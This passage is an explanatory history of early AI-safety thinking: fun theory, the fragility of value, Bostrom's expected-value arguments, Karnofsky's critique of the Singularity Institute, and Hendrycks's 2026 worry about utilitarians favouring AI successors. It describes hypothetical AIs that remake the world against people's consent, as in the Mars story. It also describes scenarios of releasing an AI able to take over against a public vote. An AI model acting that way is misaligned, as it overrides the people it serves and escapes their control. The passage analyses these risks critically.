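The later posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which Yudkowsky and Hanson both contributed, and then moved to the LessWrong forum. Yudkowsky no longer thought that a superintelligence would discover by itself what was worthwhile. *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) summarised his advice for writers imagining a "Eutopia", a good place where people might want to live.

Yudkowsky's first rule was to picture an ordinary day after people have got used to their new life. A tired peasant is delighted to hear that he will never have to work again, but two months later he may be bored. A better world should therefore replace drudgery with more worthwhile challenges. People should grow more capable over time and do interesting things for themselves, with tools they understand. Their lives should keep improving in ways they can't fully predict.

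Several of the laws concern the size of society. Our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where a person had a fair chance of being the best at something and of influencing group decisions. Six billion people would form 120 million such bands, each with its own best flute player, but there is only one best player if everybody competes together. Yudkowsky also warned that extra choices can make life worse. For example, a person who must refuse a dangerously addictive drug every day could be harmed by a single lapse in willpower.

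He allowed for some pain but thought the present balance between pain and pleasure was badly wrong, since the pain a torturer with simple tools can cause in thirty seconds far exceeds the pleasure a skilled lover can give in thirty minutes. In his view, a hot stove might still raise a blister, but two seconds of inattention should not leave anyone in a wheelchair for life.

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky applied these ideas to the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. Its citizens are healthy, beautiful and free from want, and usually live for about four hundred years before choosing to die. Superintelligent machines called Minds run everything. Yudkowsky objected that this leaves people nothing important to do, so they lose their "main character" status. He compared the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch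 so easily that the human children hardly matter.

He proposed either keeping superintelligences out of ordinary human life or changing people so that they did not mind being unnecessary. He also wanted the first superintelligence not to be conscious, if possible, so that its makers would not have already decided to replace humanity as the main character. People could then become Minds themselves at their own pace.

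One reader objected to this plan that if people could choose their own pace, somebody among six billion would become a Mind almost at once and overshadow everyone else. Another reader thought the Culture needed its Minds to protect people from would-be conquerors, which was Yudkowsky's own argument for the Sysop. Yudkowsky again suggested stable rules that are the same for everyone, as in the Nice Place to Live, though people would still depend on a machine to maintain the rules.

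### The fragility of value

*Value is Fragile* (2009) explains why Yudkowsky thought a small mistake in an AI's goals could ruin all of this. He argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it was shaped by a goal system that had inherited human values in detail. He did not object to a future of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures, but he did not expect goals chosen without regard to human values to produce one.

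An AI with almost every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another AI might value the feeling of discovery or friendship but not real discoveries or friends, and so produce only the feelings. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether that was possible.

These examples suggest that some values multiply, so a future's worth falls to zero if any one of them does. If its worth were instead the sum of ten equal values, losing one would reduce it by only a tenth. Yudkowsky claimed that several values multiply, but not that all of them do.

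An AI has to try new things to find out what works, but Yudkowsky argued that if it cared only about results, it would explore less and less and need not develop boredom. Suppose it has a million turns, and on each one it can repeat its best option so far or try a new one, whose value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Searching is worthwhile until the AI finds an option with a value of about 0.999, which takes roughly a thousand attempts on average. After that, it does best to repeat that option for the remaining 999,000 turns. People, by contrast, want some novelty for its own sake.

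Hanson objected in the comments that Yudkowsky might be describing his own taste. Many people, he said, happily repeat whatever earns them money and status, and buy a new car to impress others rather than to learn from it. Another reader observed that some people enjoy playing Mario Kart thousands of times. A future that forced constant intellectual novelty on them would be worse by their standards.

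The fragility argument also assumes that one goal system controls nearly everything and pursues its goals to the limit. If many people and machines shared power, an AI without boredom might waste its own share of the universe but not everyone else's. Yudkowsky expected one AI to take control, so he did not regard shared power as much of a safeguard.

### A near miss on Mars

Yudkowsky gave his most detailed example of a near miss in the short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", published in January 2009. In it, a man named Stephen Grass wakes up in a stone cell on Mars with a beautiful woman who was created five minutes earlier. A withered figure explains that it is an AI whose maker told it to make people happy and gave it 107 precautions, such as not lying or tampering with anyone's mind.

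The AI has calculated that men and women can't make one another as happy as specially designed partners could. It isn't allowed to change human minds to make them more compatible, so it has sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere else, and has created new conscious beings as companions for them. The AI will keep Stephen apart from his wife and daughter for as long as it can, which means at least decades.

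Much of this world follows Yudkowsky's advice. Stephen will not age, his injuries heal, and guards in the air prevent lethal violence. He has plenty of food, and the settlers face the serious challenge of rebuilding science and industry themselves. But the AI has left out people's existing ties and their right to refuse. It knows how people would have wanted it programmed, but its goal gives it no reason to follow those wishes.

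One precaution does work. The AI must destroy itself if 90% of humanity asks for its death, and it disappears moments after reporting that the figure has reached 89.8%. But it had remade the world before anyone could vote, and the changes remain. A shutdown rule like this can stop further action without restoring what people have lost.

The story illustrates a less extreme loss than the examples in *Value is Fragile*. Its world still contains conscious people with plans, friendships and reasons to hope, and one reader thought it didn't sound like such a bad place. The story supports the claim that happiness and a long list of precautions may leave out something people care about deeply, but it gives less support to the claim that one omission makes the future worthless.

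### Why describe utopia at all

Yudkowsky thought people needed some hope to work for. In *Complex Novelty* he described his horror at a passage in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, an upload, has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. If that were all the future offered, Yudkowsky wrote, "I don't know if I could bring myself to try." He suspected that such visions discouraged people from signing up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. One reader later said the fun theory posts had made them much happier, because they had previously assumed everyone would die in some disaster.

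LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* notes that the posts also form part of a reply to theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God allows suffering. If a world can contain challenge and growth without torture and early death, it is harder to justify those evils as necessary for a meaningful life.

Yudkowsky distrusted comforting pictures of the future. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), he returned to his 2004 warning that a better future would horrify people of the present. His example was Benjamin Franklin, who would find parts of modern society disgusting and frightening. He added that shock is not evidence of progress, since most possible changes make things worse. One reader asked how we know that Franklin's horror would be mistaken.

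In *Building Weirdtopia* (2009), Yudkowsky asked readers to look for a third kind of society that was surprising and arguably better, because he thought utopias and dystopias both confirm what their authors already believe. His example was science. In the utopia, everybody understands physics and evolution, and in the dystopia, the public finds science boring or treasonous. In the "weirdtopia", scientists keep their discoveries secret so that other people can have the pleasure of making them. He filled in only this example and left blanks for economics, sex, government and technology.

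He had designed a fictional world to offend his own beliefs, but he began to wonder whether abolishing textbooks might be a good idea. He found the world so attractive that he had to make an effort to stop thinking about it. *31 Laws of Fun* ends by warning that imagining a much better world in detail can "suck out your soul". According to MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Seduced by Imagination*, the danger is that specific, pleasant scenarios drain people's emotional energy and make them forget how little they know about the future.

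Bostrom took another approach in "Letter from Utopia" (2008), in which a possible future self of the reader asks for help in coming into existence. The future self says that people must bring about much longer lives, greater mental powers and far deeper well-being. It asks the reader to remember the best moment of their life and says that life in Utopia is incomparably better. The letter conveys how good the future might feel without listing laws or describing a typical day. This avoids Yudkowsky's problem of false detail, but the reader has to trust that life in Utopia would be so happy.

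Few people have continued this kind of writing. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky found little recent discussion of potential utopias and much more of dystopias. His *Visualizing Utopia* argues that a world without conflict sounds dull, that describing a single way of life sounds totalitarian, and that anything very different from the present makes many people uncomfortable. A reader's dislike of a utopia may therefore have more to do with the description than with what living there would be like.

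### Whether immortality would be tedious

The best-known argument that endless life would be unbearable is older than fun theory. The English philosopher Bernard Williams made it in his 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case", named after a play by Karel Čapek. In the play, Elina Makropulos has used an elixir to stay 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent, and finally refuses another dose. Williams thought that a woman of her character had already experienced everything that could mean anything to her.

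Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires. Some desires, such as the desire to avoid toothache, apply only if you go on living. Others, such as the wish to finish a book or raise a child, give you a reason to go on living. Williams held that endless life is worth wanting only if the person living it is still you and has a life suitably connected to what you want now. If your character stays the same, you will eventually exhaust your categorical desires. If it changes enough to give you new ones, the later life may no longer meet those two conditions.

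In his fun theory, Yudkowsky wanted people to become smarter slowly enough to absorb what they had learned, so that their new interests would grow out of earlier ones. A child who loves counting may become an adult who loves number theory. The child could not have understood the adult's interests, but few people would say that the child had failed to survive.

This is a good answer for a life of a thousand years, and perhaps much longer, but it is less convincing for a life without end. Each stage of the life may care about the next, but after enough stages the connection with the first may be very weak. Yudkowsky had noticed this in 1998, when he suggested keeping earlier versions of each person alive in an archive. Someone who wants to enjoy eternity as the person they are now has more reason to worry about this than someone who wants only to see the next century and expects to want the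 same when it comes.

Williams also considered a life of endless intellectual inquiry, which is close to Yudkowsky's proposal. He doubted that any activity could absorb a person with a definite character at every moment forever. The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that people don't need a single activity like that. In his view, some pleasures wear out after one or two experiences, but others, such as music, sex and good food, can be enjoyed repeatedly with enough time in between. Ziesche and Yampolskiy make a similar allowance in their category of enjoyable processes.

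Even if Williams was right, his argument does not show that people now live long enough. He wrote that death tends to come either too early or too late. The early definition of Friendly AI included eliminating involuntary death, so a person who had tired of life after ten thousand years could still choose to die.

### Satisfaction by rewriting the mind

Peer can avoid boredom more easily, because he can make himself enjoy anything. A program that supervises his mind gives him a new passion at random intervals. Before he took up making table legs, he wrote more than three hundred comic operas and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain. Yudkowsky took the table legs as a sign that Peer had run out of better things to do, though a reader pointed out that the program might have picked them at random.

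Yudkowsky thought Peer's complete satisfaction made little difference. A person who can edit their emotions could be just as satisfied playing noughts and crosses, so their satisfaction doesn't show that the activity is worth doing. He objected that Peer learns nothing from making another table leg, and that a mind which changes so little "is scarcely experiencing time".

But Yudkowsky's own 2002 proposal also involved rewriting emotions, since he would have attached drives like hunger to abstract problems. He admitted that this was arbitrary, but replied that the human love of fat is arbitrary too and that an interest in new problems at least leads to learning. People today might prefer his version to Peer's for that reason, because they already value learning, but they might stop valuing it after a few changes to their emotions.

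By 2009 he was more cautious. One of the 31 laws advises people to see what they can achieve by changing their surroundings before they alter their own minds, and then to prefer small mental changes to large ones. This gives them a better chance to judge each change by standards they still hold. Ziesche and Yampolskiy report that the British philosopher David Pearce has no such reservations and expects technology to make boredom impossible.

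In the online discussion *Against Against Boredom*, one participant suggests a reason to remove boredom, which is that it makes people care about how fast their lives are improving instead of how good they already are. On this view, a bored person might prefer a life that rises from 50 to 60 on some scale to one that stays at 90, and removing boredom would let them enjoy the 90. Another participant answers that people don't need to be edited if the world contains enough interesting things.

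In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having an uninteresting life. He supposes that humanity has developed nearly every technology it can, including complete control over its own mental states. People could then easily stop feeling bored, but their lives might still be monotonous. He thinks pleasure matters a great deal, and would want a life to also include rich experiences and activities that people value for their own sake.

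Bostrom finds purpose harder to preserve. Automation could make human work unnecessary, and machines or drugs could remove the practical reasons for exercise, study and much of parenting by producing the same results. People could set artificial goals, as players do in a game, or take on purposes that depend on human participation, such as honouring a tradition or keeping a promise to a friend. Yudkowsky's EverQuest kingdom combines both, because the goal is artificial but the loved one really wants it.

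Discovery is a particular problem for fun theory because the theory relies on it so heavily. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman notes that nobody can be the first to see a territory that someone else has explored, so machines might use up the discoveries that give researchers' lives a purpose. He used to dread this, but now thinks a discovery matters for what follows from it, including the discoverer's joy, and not for who made it first. Yudkowsky's secretive scientists preserve that joy by never comparing notes, even though each may have done revolutionary work in some field that thousands of others have also worked out.

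## How much good was at stake: future lives, expected value and the appeal for funds

Two papers Bostrom published in 2003 became standard sources in the community on how much good was at stake in total. Both rely on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If the best outcome is valuable enough, even a small increase in its probability is worth a great deal. The Singularity Institute cited stakes of this size to recruit supporters and raise money.

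### What a philanthropic superintelligence could do

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) found it hard to think of any problem a superintelligence could not solve or at least help solve. He thought that, with advanced nanotechnology, it could eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering. It could also reverse ageing, upload people who preferred that, revive cryonics patients, and greatly increase people's intellectual and emotional abilities. He pictured people spending their time on games, relationships and personal growth.

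He was describing what such a machine could do. Whether it did any of this would depend on its top goal, which he thought should be friendliness. He thought at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should receive a significant share of the benefits. If the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee "a very long and very good life", so he thought including everybody was more important than arguing over the exact division.

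Bostrom suggested leaving some hard questions to the machine. Its makers could ask it to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. Yudkowsky based coherent extrapolated volition on a similar idea a year later.

The makers might instead build a machine that served only them, or mistakenly give a machine a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom also warned of a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to people today but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

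He nevertheless concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people developed superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that somebody would probably build it eventually, so humanity would have to face its dangers anyway. Like Yudkowsky, he thought that if superintelligence arrived before nanotechnological weapons, it could protect people from them, so humanity might face only one of the two dangers.

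Bostrom's conclusion holds only if a delay would do little to make superintelligence safer, and he gave no estimate of how much safer a delay would make it. Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 30% chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity has a 70% chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. But if the makers of superintelligence use the extra time to cut its risk to 10%, the chance becomes 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, which is slightly better than if superintelligence had come first.

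### The lives lost in each second of delay

Bostrom's other 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", begins with the energy that stars are pouring into empty space. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people, so Bostrom set out to estimate how many potential lives are lost each year until humanity spreads through space.

Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed it contains 10^13 stars. With molecular nanotechnology, a civilisation might use one star's power to run computers at 10^42 operations a second. Simulating a human brain takes about 10^17 operations a second or fewer, so each star could support 10^25 simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10^38. If each mind lives for about a century, then delaying colonisation by a century loses 10^38 potential lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is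 roughly 3 × 10^28 lives a second, which Bostrom rounded to 10^29.

The estimate assumes that a simulated mind is a person whose life would be worth living, that the computers would work as their designers calculated, and that people could reach the stars. For readers who doubted that a computer could host a person, Bostrom offered a lower figure. If each star supported 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would prevent more than 10^13 lives, still over a thousand times the number of people alive in 2003. He said that the exact numbers mattered less than their huge size.

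### Why the same numbers favour safety

Bostrom concluded from these figures that avoiding existential catastrophe mattered more than speed, although they seem to be a reason for haste. Delay wastes only part of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose all or most of it. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

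Suppose that the usable future lasts *T* years, that each year is equally valuable, and that humanity has a probability *P* of reaching it. If expansion into space starts *d* years late, the expected value is *P* × (*T* − *d*). Raising *P* by one percentage point adds 0.01 × *T*, while a delay of *d* years subtracts *P* × *d*. The gain and the loss are equal when *d* = 0.01 × *T* / *P*.

Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years and humanity is almost certain to reach it, one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or ten million years of delay. If the chance of reaching it is only one half, the same percentage point is worth twenty million years. Bostrom advised utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being and count everybody's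 equally, to make reducing existential risk their first four priorities.

If only people already alive count, and 150,000 of them die every day, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about 0.9% of its existing value. If future people count equally and the future lasts a billion years, the required increase falls to a billionth of the existing value. Almost any useful safety work would then justify waiting, provided that no other danger grew in the meantime.

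Bostrom considered a "person-affecting" form of utilitarianism, under which only people who exist now or will come to exist matter, so a life that never begins is not a loss. If no one alive today will live long enough to benefit from space colonization, extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each person, or 240 billion years from six billion people. Bostrom thought this would be a large disaster, but roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease.

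On the other hand, some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit, and Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1%. Those people could gain billions of years of experience, so they would have an enormous interest both in avoiding catastrophe and in getting advanced technology before they died. A person-affecting utilitarian would therefore have to balance safety against speed, and "Astronomical Waste" gives no general rule for doing so.

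Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from delaying expansion into space, though his own argument treats this as smaller than the loss from failing to expand or doing it badly. Later writers usually use the phrase for that larger loss, according to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Carl Shulman, for instance, applied it to an asteroid impact that wiped out humanity.

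In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated how many future lives would be possible if civilisation used every galaxy that spacecraft could reach before the expansion of the universe carried it away. He calculated that these resources could support about 10^85 operations. Simulating a hundred-year life would take about 10^17 operations a second for 3 × 10^9 seconds, or 3 × 10^26 operations in all. Dividing the total operations by the number needed per life gives about 3 × 10^58 lives, which Bostrom stated as at least 10^58. The figure for biological humans on habitable planets would be about 10^35.

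He imagined one teardrop of joy for each of the 10^58 lives and calculated that the tears would fill the Earth's oceans every second for an unimaginably long time. He added that people had better make sure they were tears of joy. The 10^58 figure is the number of lives physics might permit if simulated people are possible, not an estimate of whether anybody will create them or how they will live. Counting biological people instead makes the figure smaller by a factor of 10^23.

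### How the Institute presented the stakes

The Institute published its introductory essay "Why Work Toward the Singularity" in 2002, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of an encyclopaedia article. A long extract survives in *singularity summit 09* (2009), a post on a technology-policy blog. The essay describes supporters who felt they were present at a critical moment in history, with a chance "to win a victory for humanity". It likens asking which problems superintelligence would solve to asking Benjamin Franklin to predict computers from his experiments with electricity. It also suggests that nanotechnology might make a million tons of bananas on a whim, but that smarter people might also work out what the bananas were for.

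According to the essay, nobody can set an upper limit on what superintelligence could do, because a greater mind might find a way around any proposed limit. Supporters could only describe a lower limit. If people can see how more or faster human thinking would solve a problem, a smarter mind can probably solve it too, perhaps by another method.

That argument about ability is reasonable, at least for problems that can be solved by thinking. It doesn't establish a minimum benefit, because a machine that could cure every disease might not do so. An essay that sets no upper limit on the benefits also makes their expected value impossible to calculate, because any probability above zero multiplied by an unlimited benefit gives an unlimited result.

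The Institute's public statements also became more cautious about dates. *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), a blog post, quotes the Institute's claim that humanity would become able to create smarter-than-human intelligence "in the next few years or decades". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote that they couldn't have much confidence that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades, but couldn't rule it out.

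They also said that it was not the Institute's job to predict whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly, since nobody would have a reason to intervene if the outcome were already fixed. They wanted "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". They described the benefits in one sentence, in which a smarter-than-human AI helps people to eradicate diseases, avert long-term nuclear risks and live more meaningful lives, and they did not mention immortality or shares of the Solar System.

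Early proponents of Friendly AI hoped to prove what an AI was trying to do, but not that it would succeed. Inspecting Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, can't show that it will win, but might show that it is searching for winning positions. The proponents still expected the first self-improving AI to shape civilisations on a scale much larger than one planet. They compared human intelligence with the first molecule that could copy itself, which mattered because everything later grew from it.

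The paper was for readers who wanted an argument about risk, while the 2002 essay was for people who might join a cause. Their different audiences explain the difference in tone better than a change of mind does, because the Institute kept using both styles. The reading list for its 2009 Singularity Summit still included the essay, and in 2011 Muehlhauser's Singularity FAQ again listed world peace, much longer lives and an end to food and energy shortages among the things a well-designed superintelligence might achieve.

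Another part of the appeal was that hardly anybody else was working on the problem. The Singularity Institute called itself the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and described the Summit as a growing source of funds. The first donations towards an important and neglected problem may do an unusually large amount of good, but only if the organisation that receives them can make progress.

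### Eight lives for a dollar

Critics of the Institute often repeated the claim that it could save eight lives for every dollar donated. They traced it to Anna Salamon's 2009 Summit talk, "How Much it Matters to Know What Matters", which she subtitled a back-of-the-envelope calculation. GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence of results, then estimated that even the best charities needed hundreds of dollars or more to save a life.

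The figure of eight lives saved per dollar does not depend on counting future generations, even though it sounds absurd. About 6.8 billion people were alive in 2009, so a million dollars would save eight million lives on average if it lowered the risk of human extinction by about 0.12 percentage points. Anyone who thinks a million dollars of research could do that should accept the figure, at least for the first few million dollars. The rate would have to fall as spending grew, because otherwise a billion dollars would lower the risk by more than 100 percentage points.

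If Bostrom's 10^58 future lives count as well, the same assumption gives about 10^49 lives per dollar, so the estimate attributed to Salamon was modest for this kind of reasoning. Both results depend almost entirely on the 0.12 percentage points, and the Institute had no experiment or track record from which to measure such an effect. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Salamon co-wrote the following year, gives no figure for lives per dollar. Yudkowsky and colleagues instead invited readers to contribute cost-benefit analyses.

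### Karnofsky's case against donating

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had questioned the Institute's case for donations since 2010. In May 2012 he set out his objections at length in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", a post on LessWrong. He wrote that he didn't recommend donating to the Institute, and that its work might increase the danger from AI.

Karnofsky imagined that a team had built a superintelligence with a goal that experts believed they had proved to be Friendly. He put the chance of disaster at more than 90% if the team switched it on, because one mistake in the theory or the code could be fatal and nobody could safely test the whole system first. He thought the Institute was overlooking a less dangerous design, which he called a tool. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it but does not drive the car. A very powerful AI might likewise answer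 questions and leave every action to people.

He also objected that the Institute's work would matter only if many separate assumptions were true, including that powerful AI would be an agent that pursues goals, that its builders would need a theory of Friendliness, and that a theory written years in advance would fit the machine they eventually built. If five independent assumptions each have a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 8%.

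He was no more impressed by the Institute than by its arguments. He saw few notable achievements, little support from outside experts, and few opportunities for its staff to learn from real-world results that they were wrong. He thought they were too confident in their own rationality.

Yudkowsky replied that a tool AI would not avoid the problem. People can check a driving route because it is short and they know what makes a route good. A plan for curing cancer might have thousands of steps that nobody fully understands, so the AI would already need to know which consequences people care about to choose a good plan or warn them about a bad one. He added that tool AI was one of many proposals that might each seem obvious to someone, and that the world needed full-time specialists to examine them. Muehlhauser accepted much of the criticism of the Singularity Institute's management and listed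 improvements he was making.

Yudkowsky's answer shows that a person's final approval of a plan offers little protection if they can't understand it. It doesn't address most of Karnofsky's doubts about the Institute, since a particular group may be badly placed to solve a real problem. Karnofsky later became much more worried about AI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation he led, gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research, and in 2017 it gave a larger grant.

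### A large number multiplied by a guess

Karnofsky also rejected the argument that, with stakes so high, even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He had explained in a 2011 GiveWell post, "Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally", that an estimate of a charity's value is itself uncertain, and that a reader should combine it with what they already know about charities in general.

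He illustrated this with a simple statistical model. Suppose that the true values of charities follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates a charity's value at *X*, and the typical error in this estimate is also *X*, because larger claims tend to rest on rougher guesses. The best revised estimate is then *X* / (1 + *X*²). Once *X* exceeds 1, a larger claim gives a lower expected value and so a weaker reason to donate. A claim of 1 gives an expected value of 0.5, a claim of 10 gives about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 gives only 0.001.

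The model depends on charities' effectiveness following a bell curve, which makes extremely good charities almost impossible. If a few are thousands of times better than the rest, as some people believe, a large estimate deserves more weight. But it still needs evidence that the charity is exceptional and that the estimate isn't badly wrong.

With 10^58 lives at stake, the expected value of a donation can also depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate. A donation with one chance in 10^30 of preventing extinction would save 10^28 lives on average, and a donation with one chance in 10^60 would save only a hundredth of a life, but these probabilities are too small to tell apart. Nobody can rule out an equally small chance that the donation causes extinction, for example by helping a reckless project, so its expected value may be negative. The same payoff applies to every other activity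 that might slightly affect humanity's survival, such as preventing nuclear war, so it isn't a reason to choose one organisation over another.

Yudkowsky had named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is a reason to believe in God. In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly false, but by a simple calculation, paying still has the higher expected value, because the stranger can always name a number of victims large enough to outweigh the low probability.

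Karnofsky acknowledged that prominent members of the Institute also rejected appeals to tiny probabilities. They thought AI had a substantial chance of destroying humanity, and that people should donate only if they found the Institute's arguments strong. This is a fair defence against the charge of Pascal's mugging, but a donor also needs to know how much a donation would reduce the danger, and a high risk of catastrophe is not evidence that a small research group can lower it.

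### The cosmos of blissful AIs

In September 2026 the large numbers drew a different criticism, that they might give people a reason to accept human extinction. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) argued that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk humanity's survival to create it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and shares the worry that AI could kill everyone.

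Bostrom estimated in 2003 that the supercluster could hold 10^38 simulated minds or 10^23 biological humans. A future of biological humans would therefore contain only a quadrillionth as many lives as one of simulated minds. His definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AIs. If conscious, happy AIs replaced humanity and filled the galaxies, the definition might not count this as a catastrophe, even though everyone alive at the time had died.

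Hendrycks accepted that perhaps no one at the companies would endorse extinction, and that they may prefer a future with some space set aside for humans. He worried about what they would do if they had to choose between guaranteed human survival and the greatest possible well-being. If the public voted to keep AIs under human control, a utilitarian might release an AI able to take over, believing that AIs would govern better and that human control would waste the well-being of countless future minds.

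Hendrycks distinguished utilitarians from accelerationists, who welcome AIs as humanity's successors because they expect them to be more intelligent or better at surviving. Yudkowsky held a view close to accelerationism in 1998, when he was willing to see humanity die out while creating something greater. Hendrycks considered utilitarianism the greater threat because it sounds compassionate and is more common among the industry's leaders. He cited estimates by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and about 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive.

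These estimates come from one researcher, and much of the other evidence concerns personal connections. Karnofsky, for example, once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive, is married to its president and now works there. Such ties show that people influenced by effective altruism have important jobs at the company, but they do not show what those people would do in the dilemma Hendrycks described. Hendrycks also quoted Tom Davidson, a researcher who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but noted that Davidson was comparing AIs with a single human ruler, not a democracy.

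As an alternative, he proposed Eigenism, a theory that weights each person's concern for others by how closely they are connected. Parents may care more for their child than for a stranger, and humans more for humanity than for its possible replacements. He also suggested that once AIs can do most of the research, the US government should block the influence of utilitarians inside the companies.

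In a forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one participant replied by pointing out that effective altruists are almost obsessively concerned with preventing human extinction. A utilitarian might also want humans to stay in control because AIs may feel nothing, or may suffer. The same participant complained that Hendrycks treated an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartial utilitarianism is wrong, without discussing whether impartiality is a good principle. Slave owners would also have found the conclusions of impartial concern unwelcome. Another participant objected that Eigenism might excuse racism or sexism, because people often feel more closely connected to those who resemble them.

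A further reply is that people who want a universe of happy AIs still have to solve the alignment problem. *Losing the Future*, on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had already argued that an AI built by present methods would probably not care about happiness or consciousness. It might have no reason to create conscious minds, and might remove its own consciousness if being conscious didn't serve its goals. If so, a utilitarian should fear an uncontrolled AI as much as anybody else. This argument loses its force if the AI's makers believe, rightly or wrongly, that they have given it good values.

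Philosophers had considered the underlying question before the essay appeared. Qureshi and Wiblin summarise a December 2025 interview in which Andreas Mogensen, a moral philosopher at Oxford, examined arguments that human extinction could be desirable. He took them seriously but concluded that people should remain committed to humanity's survival.

Bostrom's 2003 remark about tiny shares is also a partial answer. Reserving the Solar System for humans would use one star out of 10^13, so even a strict utilitarian would give up almost nothing by leaving it to them. The difficulty returns if protecting humans makes the larger future less likely. Reducing its probability by 1% would mean an expected loss of 10^11 stars, so a strict utilitarian would then have a reason to risk human lives.

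## The charge that the visions were religious

A machine that abolishes death and remakes the world has a good deal in common with a god, and people pointed this out before the Singularity Institute existed. Their favourite phrase for the Singularity, "the Rapture for nerds", came from the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. According to SF Encyclopedia, a character uses it in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). Many American evangelicals expect a Rapture in which Jesus lifts the faithful to heaven and leaves everyone else behind.

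MacLeod joked about the idea without dismissing it. In the novel, the nerds have turned themselves into superhuman minds, and the heroine has to decide whether to destroy them. In *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, Shalizi (1999) wrote that he loved the book but could not say whether the heroine was humanity's saviour, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both.

The American science journalist John Horgan made the joke a serious charge in June 2008, when the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008), he called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He found the longing for transcendence understandable, but wanted engineers to work on problems such as poverty and climate change instead of an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy.

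Horgan claimed that a longing for salvation leads people to believe in the Singularity, that their forecast has the structure of an end-time story, and that it draws effort away from present problems. Any of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Horgan's targets

In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, Horgan (2008) took his examples from Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They expected people to merge with machines and eventually live as software, so he asked neuroscientists whether that was plausible. The Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman called it "a very unlikely idea", because every brain is unique and constantly changes. Another laureate, Eric Kandel, said no one had "the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind.

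Horgan also questioned measuring a brain's power by counting the signals at its synapses, a method that gives 10^16 operations a second. He accepted that supercomputers would pass that figure within a decade, which they did in 2011, but doubted that the count captures everything a brain does.

These objections are scientific, and they count mainly against uploading. They are weaker against superintelligent AI, which does not need to copy a brain. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky admitted to Horgan that computers could not tell cats from dogs without painstaking programming. Within a few years, programs learned to do this from examples, without anyone first explaining consciousness.

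Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 and later admitted that the interview went badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. The mistake was understandable, since Scientific American described Kurzweil as a director of the Singularity Institute and a speaker at its summits. Horgan debated Kurzweil at the 2008 summit and called the event "a revival meeting for the faithful" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. But Kurzweil forecast the Singularity from trends in computing and expected it to go well, while Yudkowsky by 2008 rejected both the method and the optimism.

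### A longing for salvation

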